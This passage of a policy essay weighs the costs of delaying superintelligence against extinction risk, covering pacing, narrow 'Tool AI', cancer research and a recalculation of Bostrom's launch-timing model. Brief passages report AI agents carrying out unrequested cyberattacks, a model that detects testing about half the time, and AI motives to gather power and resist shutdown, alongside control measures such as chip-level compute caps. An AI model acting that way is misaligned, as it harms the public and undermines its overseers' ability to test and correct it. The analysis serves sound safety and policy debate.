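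A defender of speed might say that people are confused about such a strange prospect and would choose differently after reflection. Häggström calls this paternalism. He accepts some kinds of paternalism, but he objects to imposing a 95% chance that everyone dies in order to give people radical life extension. That is the highest risk at which any of Bostrom's cases favours an immediate launch. Häggström's objection is much weaker when the risk is 1%, and a proper survey of what people want would be useful in that case.

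### A mistake nobody could correct

Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, hold that AI's benefits could justify its risks only if the risks were negligible. Since "extinction is forever", they want people to develop AI slowly until the existential risk falls to around 0.001% per century. They reject the comparison with a new drug, because a drug's side effects are confined to the people who take it. They also argue that extinction could deprive humanity of the whole cosmos, in reply to enthusiasts who say that each year of delay deprives it of another galaxy.

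Their standard looks too strict if we count only living people and AI would greatly improve medicine. A 0.001% chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of 82,000 lives, about half the number of people who die every day. Suppose safety work had already reduced the risk to 0.1%. Reducing it further to 0.001% would save about 8 million lives in expectation, as many as are lost in seven weeks. If that took a year, and AI would have prevented every death in the meantime, more than seven times as many people would die because of the delay as it would save. But the delay would be worthwhile if AI would have prevented only 9% of deaths.

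Anyone who counts future generations can easily defend the standard, since by Bostrom's calculation even a tiny reduction in risk justifies years of waiting. Irreversibility is a separate reason to wait. If the world waits and learns that the danger is small, it can still launch, but nobody can undo a launch if the danger turns out to be large.

The deaths that occur during the wait are also irreversible, so keeping the option open can mean losing up to 170,000 lives a day. That loss is justified only while people are learning something that could change the decision. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic, names three "security factors": progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate its risks, and the ability to restrain its development. Restraint achieves little if the other two do not improve. Evaluation is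 especially difficult for a threshold of 0.001%, because nobody knows how to measure such a small probability for an unprecedented machine, and a rule that required proof that the risk was below the threshold might never allow a launch.

### Pacing and the benefits it postpones

Amodei published his call for pacing in September 2026, and employees of AI companies also called for it in an open letter. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. But he urged companies to improve their models more slowly because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

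Amodei saw little sense in pausing in 2023 because he could not see what researchers would have done with the time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone in a significant way, and he likens studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" to advance alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) before models reached critical levels of capability. Slowing down would also give the public time to deliberate, which the informed consent Häggström wants would require.

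If AI would end deaths from ageing, delaying it by two years would lead to deaths equal to about 1% of the people now alive. If the risk of extinction is 10% and two years of work would cut it by a fifth, the work would save an expected 2% of people now alive, twice the number lost to the delay. If the risk is only 2%, the same proportional cut would save an expected 0.4%, less than half the number lost. So, counting only people now alive, two people who agree on the proportion by which the extra time would cut the risk can still disagree about whether to delay, because they estimate the initial risk differently.

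Pacing might sacrifice fewer benefits than a full two-year delay. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez argues that today's models alone could still transform science and medicine. The difference depends on what pacing turns out to involve, and Leicht complains that nobody knows how to put it into practice. Until somebody does, nobody can calculate the lost benefits with confidence.

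By November, Amodei had made the idea somewhat more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of its benefits and because authoritarian states might build it first. He objected to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern it. As an experiment, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

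Häggström was almost speechless at how little Amodei offered. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85, when the driver needs to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. Even if each of those days postponed the end of all disease and ageing by a day, about 14 million more people would die, so the waiting would have to lower the risk by nearly 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive.

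Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that slowing down for even a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. Delaying the end of ageing by ten years would cause deaths equal to about 5% of the people now alive. If we count only people now alive, the delay can be worthwhile only if the risk starts above 5%. People who also give weight to future generations could accept the delay at a much lower starting risk.

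Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, is less worried about waiting too long. Grace, who studies forecasts of AI progress, calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating". She counts badly aimed rules as over-regulation too, because they would very often just slow AI down by accident. For people now alive, "minuscule" is too strong. If needless rules delayed an end to ageing by five years, about 200 million people would die, an expected loss equal to a 2.5% risk of extinction. Grace is right if future generations count fully and the delay eventually ends.

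The forum writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, doubts that a pause would end. Wolajacy argues that it would drive away the investors who funded recent progress, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Grace thinks a very long pause is unlikely. A permanent pause would also count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition if a world without superintelligence would realise almost none of humanity's potential. On that assumption, a pause that lowered the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% would stop being worthwhile if it had more than about an 11% chance of becoming permanent.

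## The case for narrow AI in place of superintelligence

A pause on superintelligence would cause fewer deaths if medicine kept improving during it. Some writers expect AI tools built for particular jobs to improve medicine so much that patients would lose little or nothing by waiting. One of them is Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she said that having to either accept the risk of extinction or give up cures for cancer is "a false choice".

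In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), who heads FLI, also calls for controllable tools in place of AGI. But in the chapter *Engineering the future*, he admits that a cure for all diseases would then take longer, which he calls "a real cost". If he is right, there is a real tradeoff, though a smaller one than it seems. Javorsky is right only if tools would help patients about as much as superintelligence would. She finds this plausible because she thinks data, trials and money limit medicine more than a shortage of intelligence does.

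Piper hoped that AI would end the shortage of researchers. Aguirre sees no need for a million digital geniuses, because the world already has millions of human scientists whom better tools could help. But tools alone would match Piper's thousandfold increase in research effort only if they made each scientist a thousand times as productive.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting without close human direction), generality (handling many kinds of task and adapting to new ones) and intelligence (doing those tasks very well). He uses "AGI" only for systems that match or exceed the best humans in all three. Keep The Future Human, the website for his essay, says nobody should build AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent until its makers can guarantee that the systems are secure.

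He worries least about systems with only one of the properties. A program that bids in online auctions acts alone but can do nothing else, and AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but can't do anything else either. He would permit systems with two of the properties, such as a very capable general model that only answers questions, but wants people to manage them carefully. His "Tool AI" therefore includes much more than narrow AI, and a hospital could keep its chatbot as well as its tumour detector. He thinks tools can still do harm, and compares them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. He would restrict the public release of powerful tools because criminals could use them to design chemical weapons.

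Aguirre wants governments to track large-scale computing and cap how much anyone may use to train or run an AI system. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm the systems caused, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt from this strict liability, which would give companies a financial reason to build such systems. Safety rules would also be stricter for more capable systems.

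The plan works only if developers can increase one property without increasing the others, and Aguirre admits in a footnote that this is difficult. A model that plans a drug programme well enough to advise a scientist could probably carry out much of the plan if someone connected it to laboratory software and told it to continue. Aguirre suggests building systems that plan badly, or question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. Either kind would be safer but less useful to the scientist.

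### Other ways to do without superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which FLI released in October 2025, is less demanding. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (as reprinted by the Center for AI Safety). More than 71,000 people have signed, including eight Nobel laureates by FLI's count. Its preamble welcomes AI tools for health, and the ban would cover only systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. An AI that matched the best biomedical researchers would seem to stay legal, however many copies someone ran. The text is short enough for people with very different politics to sign, but it doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the ban. Aguirre, Javorsky and the Statement all come from FLI, so their agreement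 is not independent support for the idea.

The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose is much stricter, because it would also prohibit research into better algorithms. Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a similar agreement. Under Aguirre's caps, scientists could still publish a more efficient way of training neural networks, which could later let someone build a dangerous system without exceeding the caps. A ban on such research would close that gap, but it might also slow the development of medical tools, which often use the same algorithms.

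The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Statement, has proposed a different kind of system called "Scientist AI". It would explain observations and answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. If a researcher asked why a tumour resists a drug, it could offer several explanations and suggest the experiment most likely to tell them apart. The researcher would decide whether to run it. Such a system could be general and highly intelligent, so it would lack only one of Aguirre's three properties, autonomy.

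Keep The Future Human cites an older source for these ideas, the engineer Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services" model. Drexler argued in 2019 that many separate AI services, each with a bounded task, could together do everything people want from superintelligence, so nobody would need to build a single agent with goals of its own. In drug research, one service might search the literature while others designed molecules and predicted their side effects, and people would decide which results to pursue. Aguirre concedes that systems made of separate parts may take more engineering than one enormous neural network. He thinks caps on computing would help by making the single network the less practical option, which suggests that developers might not choose the modular design without the caps.

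### What each constraint is meant to prevent

Limiting a system to one domain is meant to keep it from learning the skills it would need to escape control. A model that has learned only from protein structures can't break into a computer network or talk a laboratory worker into disabling a safeguard, however well it predicts proteins. People could still misuse it. A strict limit would also rule out AI's help with the rest of the economy, which medical progress depends on if Barnett is right about helium and MRI scanners.

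Other rules are meant to remove the motive for taking control. Aguirre observes that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI with a lasting goal of its own would have a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would forbid designs that let an AI copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. But a user can turn a question-answering model with no goals of its own into an agent that serves the user's goals, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having a simple program carry out each answer.

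A cap on computing power is meant to stop an AI from becoming far more capable than the people who oversee it, or from working too fast for them to follow. Aguirre compares people overseeing such an AI to a chief executive whose staff work a hundred times as fast as she does. He would build the cap into the chips. Chips could be designed not to connect to any chip outside an approved list, or to stop working unless the user regularly obtained a new licence. Governments would have few companies to supervise, because only a handful of firms make advanced AI chips and only one, ASML, makes the machines that etch them.

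Many medical tools would fit easily under a cap on computation. Keep The Future Human estimates that AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, used one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, the general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2023. But a fixed cap becomes weaker as researchers learn to get the same results with less computation. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given standard of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general-purpose models improved at that rate, a developer could match GPT-4 after 12 or 13 years with only as much computation as AlphaFold used.

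Human approval is meant to catch harmful actions before they happen and to stop institutions from gradually handing their decisions to machines. It works best where people can check what they approve. A chemist can test a proposed molecule on cells before agreeing to the next step, but a manager faced with thousands of lines of unfamiliar code may just click "yes". Aguirre therefore also asks the makers of any system that acts alone to state how likely it is to fail and to justify that estimate. Ideally, they would prove mathematically that, for instance, people can always shut it down. Programmers can currently write such proofs only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

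Approval would slow medicine proportionally less than most fields, because new treatments already take years to reach patients. If a new drug needs at least seven years, a month of additional checks lengthens the process by only about 1%.

### Javorsky's programme for cancer

Javorsky (2026), in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, applies the argument to cancer. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. When doctors diagnosed it in 2011, the five-year survival rate was about 20%, and 14 years later she found it was 21.9%. She rejects the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer, but a companion document, *The Roadmap Forward*, describes what she would do with AI, data and research institutions.

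She wants to fund models that scientists build for one medical problem and train on carefully labelled data. Some look for breast cancer in mammograms, and some estimate whether a new compound will be toxic by comparing it with compounds whose effects are known. Others can help surgeons judge during an operation whether any of a tumour remains. The roadmap also calls for cheaper manufacturing. CAR-T therapy, which uses modified immune cells to attack cancer, costs about $500,000 a patient, and the roadmap's goal is to lower this to between $10,000 and $20,000 by using donors' cells. That would save people who can't get the treatment now, without requiring a new discovery.

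In the interview, Javorsky said that start-ups and universities, not the large AI companies, are developing such tools. But AlphaFold, which she also praises, came from a company trying to build AGI, and her roadmap lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia among those working on computer models of cells. A ban on AGI would therefore most affect some of the organisations best able to build narrow medical AI.

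Javorsky considers data at least as important as models. AlphaFold could learn how a protein's sequence determines its shape because scientists had spent decades uploading both to a shared database, the Protein Data Bank. Cancer researchers have nothing comparable. In *AI can unlock cancer’s complexities*, Zhou (2026), who heads the Cancer Research Institute, an American charity, complains that most of them still work lab by lab and dataset by dataset. Javorsky's roadmap proposes a national collection linking patients' genes, scans, treatments and outcomes. It would also require federally funded laboratories to keep electronic records, so that the results of failed experiments are no longer lost. Javorsky also wants long studies of healthy people, similar to UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 volunteers for about two decades.

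According to the roadmap, the most valuable data would be early signs in a patient's body that show whether a treatment is working, because doctors could then finish a decade-long trial in a few years. But researchers would have to follow at least one full course of the disease to confirm that such a sign is reliable. Javorsky complains that today's patients are expected to wait for superintelligence, but many of them would also have to wait for this part of her own programme. Other parts, including wider screening and vaccination against the viruses that cause cervical and liver cancer, could save lives almost at once, though they need little AI.

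She proposes that the US National Institutes of Health fund riskier ideas, and that insurers pay for lasting remission instead of for each dose. A non-profit body would take promising but unprofitable drugs through the approval process. The FDA would approve some cancer drugs on early evidence, require further trials, and withdraw the drugs quickly if those trials failed.

Most of this programme would make superintelligence more useful as well. Even an AI far cleverer than any biologist would learn more from well-measured patients than from scattered records, and its drugs would reach people sooner through faster trials. The programme is therefore worth funding whatever happens to AGI, though it isn't by itself a reason to halt AGI. The need for better data and faster trials is a reason to doubt that intelligence alone would be enough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *F Cancer*, agrees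 most with that part of her essay. Trey Ideker, a scientist quoted in a Fortune article (Roytburg 2025), expects AI and big data to make "a massive dent in cancer" within eight years, but he doesn't expect AI alone to solve it.

### Whether AI money would go to medicine

Javorsky argues that the two goals compete for money, using a projection that private markets would spend $540 billion on building superintelligence in 2026. The US National Cancer Institute, which funds most of the country's fundamental cancer research, had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2025, or 1.3% as much.

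The comparison exaggerates the gap because one side is a whole industry and the other is a single public agency, which leaves out drug companies, charities and other governments. The $540 billion also includes data centres, which can run today's chatbots as well as train future ones.

Banning superintelligence would not move the $540 billion into the cancer budget. Companies spend that money because they hope to earn it back, and after a ban they could return it to shareholders or invest it in something else. Congress would still have to vote for any increase in the cancer budget. Keep The Future Human predicts that AI companies would spend the money on better and more specialised small systems. Some of these would presumably be medical, but companies would choose them for profit, and Javorsky herself complains that profit is a poor guide to which drugs patients need.

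She cites biotech funding as evidence that AI already takes money from medicine. She writes in the essay that biotech's share of funding is at a 20-year low, and she said in the Center for Humane Technology interview that venture funding for new biotech ideas was at a 10-year low. Biotech's share can fall because AI companies raised so much, even if biotech firms raised as much as before. A fall in the amount biotech firms raised is better evidence, although high interest rates could also have caused it.

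A 1.3% tax on the projected AI spending would raise enough to double the National Cancer Institute's budget without stopping any AI development. A ban would reduce that spending, and so reduce the tax revenue. The comparison is therefore a much better argument for a larger cancer budget than for halting superintelligence.

More money might not bring proportionally more progress, either. In an online debate, one participant thought the AI industry spent $200 billion a year on research and proposed moving that money to longevity research, which received less than $10 billion. Another guessed that AGI would be the better investment for someone who cared only about longevity, because people are bad at turning money into medical progress on demand. Javorsky partly agrees. She says that the growth of medical knowledge has brought few additional treatments, so she wants to reform research institutions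 as well as fund them.

### Keeping today's models or redirecting their computers

Someone who doubts that narrow tools are enough could still oppose building stronger models. Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do now, and would go on finding new uses for them. Narrow AI would not have to do all the work, because doctors and scientists would keep their general-purpose assistants. Keep The Future Human quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. However, he was not talking about cures, and a model that writes excellent office reports may contribute little to a drug laboratory.

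A freeze would also preserve whatever dangers today's models have. Rodriguez reports that the testers of OpenAI's model Astra could not say whether it was safe. It could tell about half the time that it was being tested, she writes, so its good behaviour in tests proves little. A freeze would at least give researchers time to find out before a stronger model arrived. Rodriguez also considers milder rules, such as a slowly rising limit on training computation. General-purpose models would then keep becoming more useful to medicine, but they might also become more dangerous.

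In a column for Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that the leading AI developers promise to use at least 75% of their computing power to run models for users. He cites an estimate that they use less than 40% for this and the rest to build better models. He also wants the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science, to cure cancer before the president's term ends in January 2029.

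Thayer's plan would slow the development of superintelligence but not prevent it. If developers now use 60% of their computing power to build better models, his rule would cut that to 25%. Once their total computing power had grown to 2.4 times its current level, 25% would provide as much as 60% does today. Users would also decide how to use most of the computing power promised to them, and they might choose software or entertainment over cancer research.

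The part aimed at disease is much smaller. AI developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing to the Genesis Mission, equal to a third of the National Cancer Institute's annual budget. According to Roytburg, the US Department of Energy is also building two supercomputers in a billion-dollar partnership with the chip maker AMD, but cancer researchers will share them with people working on fusion and national defence. Thayer thinks computation may now be the bottleneck in biomedical discovery, which is nearly the opposite of Javorsky's view. His deadline looks impossible if she is right that most cancer trials must follow patients for five or six years.

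### A ten-year wait with supervised AI

Another participant in the online debate suggested waiting about ten years before building AI far beyond human ability, and meanwhile using closely controlled AI systems at or slightly below the level of the best human experts. The participant thought this would probably be worthwhile even for someone who gave no weight to future generations, especially if these systems could greatly reduce deaths during the wait.

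The UN projects 696 million deaths between 2027 and 2036, equal to 8.5% of the people now alive. If superintelligence would have prevented all of them, delaying it for the decade is worthwhile for people now alive only if the delay lowers the risk of extinction by at least 8.5 percentage points. If supervised AI prevented a quarter of those deaths during the delay, a reduction of 6.4 points would be enough.

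Such systems would be general and highly capable rather than narrow, and only their supervisors would keep them from having all three of Aguirre's properties. The proposal may also require companies to build stronger models than today's, which the freeze Rodriguez describes would forbid. The proposal therefore depends on people being able to control AI of roughly expert level for ten years, possibly in a great many copies.

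### What the case depends on

The number of deaths caused by waiting depends on how many more deaths superintelligence would prevent than the permitted AI does. Let S be the share of all deaths that superintelligence would prevent, and N the share that permitted AI prevents in the meantime. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay is justified if it reduces extinction risk by at least 0.8 × (S − N) percentage points, instead of 0.8.

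| Share of deaths that permitted AI prevents | Reduction needed if superintelligence would prevent all deaths | Reduction needed if it would prevent two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 points | 0.53 points |
| 9% (half of cancer deaths) | 0.73 points | 0.46 points |
| One third | 0.53 points | 0.27 points |
| Half | 0.40 points | 0.13 points |

If superintelligence would end all death from disease and ageing, even a medical achievement as great as halving cancer deaths would lower the required reduction only from 0.80 to 0.73 points. Improvements in cancer tools therefore don't make the choice a false one for anyone who expects that much from superintelligence. The choice is false only if S and N are nearly equal, so Javorsky's argument depends at least as much on S being low as on N being high.

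The permitted AI also has to work soon enough, since a database that takes fifteen years to build won't help during a five-year halt. Aguirre argues that humanity can wait for a safe version of AGI because almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits. About nine in ten people now alive would still be alive after ten years, but roughly a quarter would have died after thirty, unless the tools had saved many of them.

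The halt also has to avoid slowing the AI it permits. Narrow medical tools need chips, algorithms and engineers that developers of superintelligence also use, and scientists can use general-purpose models to write the code for narrow ones. If a halt slowed those tools too, N would fall at a time when patients could not expect treatments from superintelligence either.

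## How long it would pay to wait: Bostrom's 2026 model

People who agree that the world should wait for safer AI may still disagree about whether to wait one year or thirty. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom looks for the launch date that would give people now alive the most expected years of life. He compares the decision to a heart patient's choice of when to have surgery. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a daily risk of death that slowly grows. Surgery could kill the patient at once or add many healthy years, and waiting may be wise if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

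Other writers had likened AI development to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects that comparison because it implies that not developing AI is safe. He reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observing that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds superintelligence.

This is true of individuals, but humanity carries on because people have children. The heart patient is a good stand-in for the world only on the person-affecting view, which counts the interests of existing people alone. Bostrom told a reader online that he would not endorse this view as the right one all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile.

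### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model has only two options, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without it people have 40 more years to live on average, a figure he gets by subtracting the world's median age (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (about 73). He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If that rate never changed, people would live for roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

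If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. It would be 67% if the 60 years were also twice as good as life is now.

The calculation assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten did, and the others lived as long as they do today, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would still be 77%. But the average does not show that nine people in ten would run the risk for no benefit.

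A high limit in this comparison is no reason to launch today. A patient might accept a 90% chance of dying in surgery if the only alternative were no surgery, but still postpone the surgery for a month if waiting cut the risk to 50%.

### Finding the best date

To compare launch dates, Bostrom needs to know how fast people die and how fast safety work lowers the danger. His formula uses these quantities:

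- t is the number of years until launch.
- m₀ is the mortality hazard before launch, the yearly rate at which people die. He sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match 40 years of remaining life.
- m₁ is the mortality hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- p₀ is the extinction risk if the launch took place today.
- r is the rate of safety progress. If a year's work lowers the risk by a fraction g, then r = −ln(1 − g), which expresses the same progress as a continuous rate. For 10% a year, r is 0.105.

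After t years, the risk has fallen to p₀e^(−rt), and a share e^(−m₀t) of the people now alive are still living. Their expected years of life are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the share who survive until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. On the best date, waiting a moment longer neither raises nor lowers the total. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives

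p₀e^(−rt) × (m₀ + r) = m₀ − m₁

and solving for t gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, any wait loses more than it gains, so the best choice is to launch at once.

If the risk today is 20% and safety work lowers it by 10% a year, the expression in brackets is 0.20 × 0.130/0.0243, or about 1.07. Dividing its logarithm, 0.071, by 0.105 gives a wait of 0.67 years, or about eight months. By then the risk has fallen only to 18.6%.

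Faster safety progress can lengthen the best wait or shorten it. With the same starting risk of 20%, the best choice is an immediate launch if the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting achieves so little. If it falls by 50% a year, the best wait is 2.6 years. If it falls by 99% a year, nine and a half months are enough to remove nearly all of it. Bostrom finds long waits only where the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but steady. With a risk of 99% that falls by 1% a year, for example, the best wait is 35.5 years. (His table gives 14.3 years for a risk of 95% at the same rate of progress, but this looks like a slip, since his formula gives 31.4.)

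### The death rate in the model

The eight-month answer depends on a mortality rate that is much too high. At 2.5% a year, about 205 million people would die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the people now alive. Over ten years, 22% of them would die at his assumed rate, whereas the UN projects deaths equal to 8.5% of today's population.

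The mismatch arises because people do not die at a constant rate. A 30-year-old may expect to live about another 45 years, but far fewer than one in 45 30-year-olds die each year. Most deaths among people now alive are decades away, but assuming a constant hazard of 1/40 a year moves many of those deaths into the next few years, which makes waiting look more than three times as deadly as it is.

The formula can be corrected without rebuilding the model. Let m(t) be the death rate, t years from now, among the people who are alive today. Working through the same derivative with a changing death rate gives

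p₀e^(−rt) × (m(t) + r) = m(t) − m₁

Only the death rate at launch matters in this condition, not average remaining life expectancy, because the people who lose out from a short postponement are those who die during it.

With an annual death rate of 0.75%, a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait is 11.4 years instead of eight months. Ageing shortens this somewhat. The UN expects 74.9 million deaths in 2036. If we exclude children born between now and then, the death rate among people alive today would be a little over 0.9%. The best wait is then between nine and ten years, with a risk at launch of about 7%.

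If the launch came after eight months, about 81% of people now alive could expect to survive both the wait and the launch. If it came after nine and a half years, about 85% could, which is some 350 million more people.

Bostrom's paper does not include this recalculation. All his appendices start from a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%. Where the rate changes, it does so only once AGI exists, either falling to 1/1,400 or doubling to 1/20. A reader who rebuilt the model in code changed only its ethical assumptions and kept the 2.5% death rate.

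Many of his results still hold after the correction. The 97% limit does not change, because it depends on total years of life and not on when people die. If safety progress is 10% a year, launching at once is still best when the risk is low, but the threshold falls from 18.6% to 6%. If progress is extremely fast, at 90% a year, the best wait with a starting risk of 20% rises only from 1.3 years to 1.8. At 1% a year, an immediate launch is still best. The death rate matters most when safety progress is moderate, which may well be the realistic case.

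### How much a year must lower the risk

Rearranging the same condition shows when it pays to go on waiting. If p is the present risk and m the present death rate, the risk has to be falling by more than

m × (1 − p) − m₁

a year. The first term is the share of people who would die during the year and whom a successful launch would have saved. The second is small and counts in favour of waiting, because a year spent waiting is still a year of life, worth 1/1,400 of what a successful launch would bring.

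| Extinction risk if launched now | Yearly fall needed at Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | Yearly fall needed at the present death rate (0.75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.40 points | 0.67 points |
| 5% | 2.30 points | 0.64 points |
| 20% | 1.93 points | 0.53 points |
| 50% | 1.18 points | 0.30 points |

If the risk starts at 20%, progress of 10% a year lowers it by about 2.1 percentage points a year at first. That reduction is barely more than the 1.93 points in the middle column, so Bostrom's model favours only a short wait in that case. The reduction is about four times the 0.53 points in the last column.

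The required fall in risk is always below the 0.8 points that a simple count of deaths suggests, and it shrinks as the risk grows, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in a failed launch anyway. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) had already weighed falling AI risk against the danger of waiting, but it measured that danger by the background risk of extinction rather than by individual deaths.

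These thresholds assume that a successful launch would give each person 1,400 years of life. Suppose instead that it would add 20 years, and that the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone however long we wait. With a one-year wait, people lose an average of 0.12 years each, because 0.75% of them die before the launch and miss an 80% chance of gaining 20 years. But the wait also delays the 20% risk of death by a year, which gains them an average of 0.2 years each. They therefore benefit from waiting even though safety work achieves nothing. The case for an early launch depends on superintelligence defeating ageing, or coming close to it.

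### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

People may value a year of life in the 2900s less than a year of life now, so Bostrom discounts future years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the centuries after a successful launch lose most of their value, but dying soon is still nearly as bad as before, so people have less reason to hurry. In the 20% case, the best wait in his model rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

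Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, and people still discounted the future at 3%, the best choice in Bostrom's model for the same case would be to launch immediately.

Neither assumption has this effect alone. Someone who discounts the future but expects life to be equally good before and after the launch loses little by waiting, because a year of one replaces a year of the other. Someone who expects a better life but does not discount also loses little, since one good year is lost out of the equivalent of 2,800. Discounting shrinks that total to about 65, so postponing the better life by a year is as bad as adding 1.5 percentage points of risk. But even an infinitely good future, with progress of 10% a year, would justify launching immediately only if the risk were below 34% on Bostrom's figures, or 26% at the present death rate.

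Bostrom also considers risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die immediately, although the average number of years is the same whether or not they toss it. He normally assumes that the value of a lifespan grows as its length to the power 0.74, so doubling the length makes it 1.67 times as valuable. Health economists have estimated this power at between about 0.65 and 0.85. Applying these estimates to lives of many centuries is a guess, because nobody has had to choose between such lives.

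The next table shows the combined effect of these assumptions for a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year. Each row adds one assumption to those in the rows above. The last column uses a constant death rate of 0.75%, so it slightly overstates the figures for longer waits.

| Assumptions | Best wait at Bostrom's death rate | Best wait at the present death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only length of life matters | 8 months | 11.4 years |
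| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 13.6 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | None | 2.4 years |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 4.8 years |

Correcting the death rate lengthens the best wait in every row, but by very different amounts. Under all of Bostrom's standard assumptions, the best wait is about five years instead of one. It is about a decade for someone who wants the longest possible life and does not discount. People who disagree in this way have different values, so research on AI safety would not settle their disagreement.

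### Who would gain from an early launch

An average over the whole world also hides differences between people. If safety progress is 10% a year and only length of life matters, an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying in the coming year should favour launching immediately at any risk below about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to bring, and should be happy to wait as long as the risk is falling. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

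Prioritarianism is the view that benefits to the worst off should count for more than equal benefits to others. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. He finds that the argument also holds for the global poor, who have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

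A prioritarian could reply that the old have already had many years of life, so the young are worse off. Bostrom answers with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a doctor has one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong to give the 10-year-old a stronger claim just for having lived less so far. He suggests that the bad luck lies in having a short life in total.

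Bostrom gives more attention to the idea that a life is complete at about 70 years. If so, the old would have little to gain from superintelligence and the young a great deal to lose, so the best launch date would be much later. He suspects that people find the idea attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but little evidence of whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives for several more centuries.

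Different interests could also make a delay last too long. Bostrom warns that if the people who decide are always neither very old nor very sick, each new group may have its own reasons to postpone the launch again. One reader asked whether people who repeated the calculation every year would find the same wait each time, and so never launch. In the model they would not, because the risk is lower each time.

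### Waiting after AGI exists

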